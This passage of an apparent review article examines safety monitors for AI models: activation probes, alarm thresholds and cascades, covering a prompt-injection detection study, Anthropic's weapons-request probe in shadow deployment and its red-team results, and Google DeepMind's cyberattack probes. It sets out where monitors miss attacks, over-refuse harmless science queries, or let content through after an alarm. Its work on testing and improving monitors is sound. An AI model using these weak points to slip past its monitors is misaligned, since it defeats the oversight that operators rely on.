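Kale and Vishwanath's task is easier than Gao's because the injected text is already in front of the model, whereas Gao's monitors have to predict what the agent will do about it. Kale and Vishwanath also added harmless examples that closely match the attacks, such as the same point in a conversation without the injection. Before they added these, their probes had partly learned to recognise the position in the conversation. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 for the improved one. An operator who is able to check every injection for signs that the agent obeyed it may therefore do better with a probe for injections than with a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

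### ST-WebAgentBench

In this test, an agent operates SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, through a web browser. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.850 for the text monitor. The test produced 2,237 moments at which the agent was about to act, but moments from the same task template are closely related, and Gao had only 23 harmless templates for setting thresholds.

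The Beta bound requires 59 independent harmless units for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. With only 23 units, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The realized FPR and TPR are then both zero however good the monitor is, so the study reports that it *abstained* and gives no error rates.

Gao could still have set the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores. A threshold set this way has a true FPR above 10% in about 9% of samples and above 5% in about 31%. An operator willing to accept a 10% risk, rather than a 5% risk, of exceeding the 10% FPR budget could therefore have used it, but relaxing the risk limit after seeing the data would defeat the purpose of fixing the rule in advance.

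### Three reasons an alarm rule can fail

Gao separates three failures, which call for different remedies.

When there are too few harmless units, the data support either no threshold for the budget, as on ST-WebAgentBench, or only a very strict one, as on high-stakes inputs. Collecting more harmless units solves this.

An alarm rule can miss its TPR target even with enough data if too many harmful cases score below the highest-scoring harmless ones. For refusal prediction at the 5% budget, Gao had 372 harmless requests, enough to use the 12th-highest score as the threshold. Removing the safety margin raised the TPR only to 74.8%, short of the 80% target. At the 10% budget, removing the margin raised the TPR to 81.3%, but the realized FPR was then 11.4%, so that near miss is partly due to sample size. Better separation requires a better probe or different training data.

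A threshold that meets the budget on the data used to set it can exceed the budget when the data change, as happened on AgentDojo at the 10% budget. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a monitor that compares texts and doesn't use activations. The monitor raised no alarms on the 192 harmless replies used to set its threshold. On new task templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. A larger sample of the old data wouldn't have helped, because the operator needs harmless cases like the new ones to set the threshold.

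A single setting can have several of these problems. On AgentDojo, the activation monitor exceeded its 10% false-positive budget and caught almost nothing at a 5% false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold on better data would therefore reduce the false alarms but probably wouldn't produce a useful detector.

### Training for the strict end of the curve

If a probe separates cases poorly in the tail, one possible remedy is to train it for that part of the ROC curve. Ordinary training tries to give every harmless example a low score, including the many that are nowhere near the threshold. Training for partial AUROC concentrates on the highest-scoring harmless examples. For FPRs from 0 to 10%, the quantity to maximise is

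share of correct pairs = (1 / (P·K)) · Σ Σ [harmful score i > harmless score j],

where i runs over all P harmful examples, j runs over the K harmless examples that make up the top 10% of harmless scores, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Small changes in the weights usually don't alter this count, so training needs a smooth approximation. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) belongs to a long line of machine-learning research on this problem.

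Gao tried the method on the activation monitor for refusals, using the highest score within each request:

| Training | AUROC | Realized FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 10% | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

AUROC fell, yet the new monitor caught more refusals with fewer false alarms.

The evidence that the training method itself works is weak. Gao had already seen the test results and calls the run exploratory. The gain is about 16 more detections among 491 refused requests, with no interval for the difference. A variant that concentrated on FPRs up to 5%, which Gao fixed separately, reduced the TPR at the 5% budget from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because it learns from only half as many harmless examples, so a few unusual ones can have a large influence. The exploratory run shows that AUROC and detection at a fixed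 budget can move in opposite directions on real data, but it is no reason to expect partial-AUROC training to help in general.

### How much weight the study can bear

Gao, the study's only author, published it in October 2026. Others can recompute the results from the stored scores, but they can't rerun the agents or retrain the monitors with the published files. An error in how Gao collected the activations would therefore be hard for them to find.

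The 80% requirement is a choice, and Gao doesn't claim it suits every operator. With a requirement of 70%, refusal prediction would have passed on detection at both budgets. At the 10% budget, its TPR of 78.2% has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 82%, so the true rate could be 80% or higher. The detection rates are more informative than the verdicts, because a TPR of 72% at a realized FPR of 2.4% could be useful in the first stage of a cascade but inadequate for a monitor that works alone.

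The small tests weaken some conclusions more than others. Two detections in 38 harmful AgentDojo cases give an exact 95% interval of 0.6% to 18% for the TPR, so detection at the 5% budget was clearly poor on cases like these. Adding two harmful cases to reach the required 40 couldn't have changed that. But a test this small could hardly have shown that a monitor was good, because the monitor would have had to catch at least 36 of the 38 cases for the interval to lie entirely above 80%.

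Both prospective tests use one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covers only one type of attack. Gao didn't pick the four settings at random, so they don't show how often monitors on model internals fail. Neither prospective test produced an alarm rule that worked, but a larger test with a better probe might.

The study also doesn't measure how much reviewer time an alarm takes or how much work it blocks. Reading the activations added no detectable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. The text monitor on AgentDojo needs forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, yet at the 10% false-alarm budget it caught only two more harmful cases than the activation monitor. An operator might reasonably prefer the activation monitor just because it needs less computation, but would first have to bring its false alarms back within the budget.

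## What developers report from production systems

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described probes that their companies use in products. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's monitor on a month of real traffic and reported how often it would have refused a query. Kramár and colleagues reported error rates on labelled test sets, some of them built from real traffic. Their findings helped Google add probes to Gemini, but their paper gives no alarm rates from the live product.

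### A month of traffic at Anthropic

Anthropic's system looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is the single-threshold cascade described earlier, with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a second classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the two outputs, using their values before the sigmoid:

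final value = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −6, the final value is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore cancel a strong alarm from the probe.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in *shadow deployment*, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

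The paper doesn't explain how the researchers set the thresholds for this system. Two earlier systems, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries in Anthropic's own traffic. Those thresholds therefore produced fewer refusals than intended, unlike the thresholds set on curated instructions in the jailbreak experiments.

### How smoothing and the training loss suppress isolated alarms

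Cunningham and colleagues take two measures against isolated false alarms. The first is the smoothing over 16 tokens mentioned earlier. Suppose a harmless text has a value of −2 at every token except one, where it is 8. Without smoothing, that token would score 0.9997. With smoothing, the average over a window containing it is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. A passage with a value of 3 at every token still scores 0.95.

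The exponential moving average that replaces this window in operation is

new average = a · new value + (1 − a) · old average.

A smaller a smooths more. With a = 0.12, this smooths about as much as a window of 16 tokens, and the single 8 raises the average from −2 to about −0.8. With a = 0.5, it smooths about as much as a window of three tokens, and the 8 raises the average to 3.

The second measure changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Each exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe makes a prediction at every token. The simplest loss would average the log loss over all tokens. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the token at position t the weight

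w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s,

where z_t is the smoothed value. Suppose a harmless exchange has 1,000 positions, of which 990 have a value of −4 and ten have a value of 3. The ten high positions get 92% of the weight. The loss is then about 2.8, compared with 0.05 for a simple average, so training pushes hard against even a short burst of suspicion in a harmless text.

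The weighting also helps the probe avoid inflated scores on harmless openings. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. A simple average pulls the prediction for that paragraph towards 0.5, because the paragraph is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The weighting gives low-scoring tokens in the harmful exchange almost no influence, so the probe can score the paragraph low in both exchanges and raise the score only when the harmful content appears.

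Cunningham and colleagues tested these changes with every threshold set to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe with both changes missed the fewest attacks, and the probe with neither missed the most. This is good evidence that the changes improve detection at a strict threshold, but the test didn't measure how many isolated false alarms each change prevents.

### Two baselines, 0.38% and 0.073%

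Cunningham and colleagues call their 0.05% much lower than the 0.38% of Anthropic's previous system. That figure comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their classifiers were language models, fine-tuned on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, and didn't use probes. But the 2026 paper also has a table in which the "last generation" refuses only 0.073%:

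| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two baselines come from different systems and different measurements. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without chemical weapons classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points. The 0.073% comes from a newer implementation, which covers a wider range of forbidden topics, in its first week on production traffic.

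The thresholds also differed. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat queries, and an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations. The newer implementation had a limit of 0.1%. The unit being counted may also have changed, since the 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 paper defines its flag rate as a share of queries.

The new system's refusal rate of 0.050% is 87% below one baseline but only about a third below the other, which is 0.073%. The second comparison is fairer because the same team measured that baseline on similar topics. The cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate, 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it cut compute use to an eighth.

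### What a flag rate reveals

The 0.05% is a flag rate, because nobody published labels that separate correct refusals from false ones. With π for the base rate,

flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The flag rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so the FPR can't be higher than the flag rate as long as the monitor flags harmful queries at least as often as harmless ones. For Anthropic's system, the FPR is at most 0.05%, or one harmless query in 2,000. A month of traffic probably contains enough queries that chance hardly affects this figure.

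The flag rate on its own says nothing about missed harm. All four rows below describe a monitor that flags 500 of a million queries:

| Harmful queries per million | TPR | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 491 | 1 | 0.049% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 499 | 9 | 0.050% |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 | 450 | 0.045% |

Knowing the base rate, π, would put an upper limit on the detection rate (TPR). Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so the TPR is at most the flag rate divided by π. If one query in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that flags 0.05% of traffic could catch at most half of the harmful queries. Anthropic hasn't published a base rate with these results.

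Users don't see refusals during shadow deployment, so they don't rephrase refused questions and resend them. Once the system is live, such retries could raise the flag rate even if the classifiers stay the same.

### False alarms in particular subjects

Like the nurses in the earlier example, people who work near a forbidden topic may see false alarms far more often than the average user. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags fell on them, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of those queries.

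Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on 1,000 chemistry-related queries that they used Claude to select from WildChat. The guarded model itself refused 3.6% of the queries, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused on ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

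These figures are old and come from classifiers that didn't use activations. Larger classifiers had lower false-positive rates on both exams at the same detection rate. The researchers also listed permitted subjects, such as the chemistry of cooking and batteries, and trained the classifiers on examples generated from the list. Without those examples, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limits on false positives. When a classifier refused too much in some subject, the researchers could add that subject to the list and retrain.

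The newer probe may have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers they compared it with, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. They do not report how many more it flagged.

Another remedy is to lift blocks for vetted users. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language-model classifier checks the conversations the probe flags. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals apply to have blocks lifted for work such as penetration testing. This reduces false alarms for a group that would otherwise see many, without loosening the threshold for everyone. NeuralTrust gives no error rates for the system.

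### Why red-teaming is a separate measure

To find out what the monitor misses, Anthropic pays people to try to get past it, which is called *red-teaming*. Participants look for a single approach that works on eight test questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an approach gets more than five of them answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In the table, the intervals are exact 95% intervals that treat the vulnerabilities as independent events:

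| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence. If the system had been as easy to break as the previous generation, the expected number of vulnerabilities would have been 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the payments and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare.

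The figure of five vulnerabilities per million queries counts approaches, each of which can work many times, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful queries that the monitor misses. The queries also include failed experiments that would never have produced a dangerous answer, and they aren't a random sample of harmful traffic because red-teamers adapt to refusals. The result depends on who takes part and how hard they try. No participant found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did so using automated tools and considerable effort.

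A test on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges comes closer to measuring a TPR. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which would suggest a TPR of 98.6%. But an attack can also fail because the model gives a useless answer. In the 2025 study, a model without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of red-team prompts. If the same share applied to the 7,000 exchanges, the probe would have missed about a tenth of the harmful answers, and its TPR would be about 90%.

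Red-teaming can also reveal faults outside the classifier. In the 2025 programme, one participant seemed to have beaten the system, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after an alarm. A test that only checks whether the score passed the threshold would have counted this as a detection. It also would not show whether an alarm came too late. When Sharma and colleagues cut off replies at the moment of the alarm, 117 of 10,000 attacks had already produced harmful content.

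A good red-teaming result means little unless the flag rate is also known. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming the 2025 prototype, and none found an approach that worked on all ten questions then in use. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version for the same group of weapons refused about 1.74% and blocked more of the recorded attacks.

### How Google DeepMind weighs errors

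Kramár and colleagues built probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the probes' thresholds using a weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on *hard negatives* 2. Hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened.

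With weights of 50 and 5, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each additional percentage point of FPR on ordinary prompts raises TPR by at least ten points. Under the rule given earlier for weighing misses against false alarms, this amounts to treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm when one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The weight of 2 for hard negatives affects the final comparison between probes but apparently not the thresholds, since the validation data listed in the paper include no hard negatives.

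The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. They publish both sets of results. These are the figures for the probe they selected for further tests:

| Error rate | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| FPR, ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| FPR, short hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
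| FPR, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |

The two columns may come from different training runs, because the weights also affect which run the researchers pick. Even so, the table shows that a single false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. A security professional would see roughly ten times as many false alarms as an ordinary user.

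The figure for ordinary short prompts is the most reliable because it comes from 33,132 test prompts. It is also a realized FPR on a new kind of prompt, since the researchers set the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding and tested it on coding prompts. The percentages for hard negatives are consistent with samples of only 149 short prompts and 61 conversations, so the exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 3% to 12% and 5% to 22% respectively.

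### Long prompts

The long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues made the harmless ones by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions from the short test set. They kept the thresholds that they had set on short prompts, and for some probes the FPR rose enormously:

| Probe | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
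| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |

The difference comes from how the probes combine tokens, since taking a maximum gives longer texts more chances to cross the threshold. The earlier formula for repeated chances makes a long prompt equivalent to about 150 independent short ones for the MultiMax probe, 14 for the linear probe and fewer than 2 for the selected probe.

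MultiMax has several *heads*, each of which gives every token a value. The probe's score is the sum of each head's highest value. Suppose there are two heads, and one token gets the values 5 and −3 while another, far away, gets −3 and 5. Each token's values sum to 2, but the probe's score is 5 + 5 = 10. With 20 heads and a million tokens, the probe can add up 20 extremes from unrelated places. The version with ten heads had a much smaller increase, from 0.3% to 7.76%.

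The linear probe uses a moving average with a = 0.5, which provides little smoothing. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with weights computed by the probe, and uses the highest average as the score. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, and taking the maximum keeps a short harmful request from being averaged out across a million harmless tokens.

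The attention probe takes a weighted average over the entire prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they write that such probes raise too many alarms on long prompts.

A separate threshold for long prompts could solve part of the problem with the maximum. With misses weighted 1, which leads to stricter thresholds, the MultiMax probe's FPR on long prompts fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while it still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. A threshold set on long harmless prompts might reduce the FPR much further with an acceptable loss of detection, but the paper doesn't test this.

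The exact figures also depend on chance in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Results for MultiMax probes varied especially widely, so another run might have had an FPR far from 82%. The error bars on the overall comparison are also wide, and they reflect only variation between runs, not sampling error in the test set. The researchers conclude that they can't recommend one type of probe as the best. Still, the difference between 1% and 82% is far too large to be due to sampling error in a test set with 812 long harmless prompts.

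### Why the first stage of a cascade can be loose

Anthropic's cascade refuses an exchange only if it scores above the thresholds of both stages. The second stage can correct a false alarm from the first-stage probe, but it never sees an attack the probe misses, so the TPR of the whole cascade is at most the TPR of the probe. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and limit it by the cost of running the second stage instead of by a strict false-positive rate. In their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted sending about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

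In that earlier cascade, the first classifier ran on all traffic and used a third as much compute per input as the second, which ran on 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. With a probe, which uses almost no compute, as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055, which is the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports.

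Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which the probe has two thresholds. The lower one can be loose, but the upper one has to be strict because the system flags prompts that score above it without sending them to Gemini, where false alarms could be corrected.

To find good pairs of thresholds, the researchers start by using Gemini to classify every case in the validation data. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end where doing so adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Some steps reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies cases that Gemini gets wrong. A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The researchers also used the test data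 to choose the best point, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

### Production data and academic tests

Anthropic's figures show how often a monitor raises an alarm on the traffic it was built for, which academic studies can't measure. The sample includes real user inputs and is far larger than the few hundred harmless cases in most academic tests. An FPR of at most 0.05% is also 20 times stricter than the 1% that many benchmarks use.

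But outsiders can't check the result or work out the other error rate, because Anthropic has published neither labels for the flagged queries nor the production thresholds, and Google DeepMind's test prompts are private. Academic papers usually publish their labels and thresholds, so readers could see, for example, that Gao's monitors missed their detection targets despite high AUROCs.

Labels for the flagged queries would be the easiest addition. A few hundred would give a good estimate of precision, and hence of the FPR. Missed harm is much harder to measure. If reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged queries and found nothing harmful, the rule of three means that up to about 300 harmful queries per million could have gone unflagged. Even if all 500 flags per million were correct, the TPR could be as low as 62%, and if only 50 were correct, it could be 14%. Reviewers could instead read the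 54,500 queries per million that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared, where misses are probably more common, but they would not find the harmful queries that the probe gave a low score.
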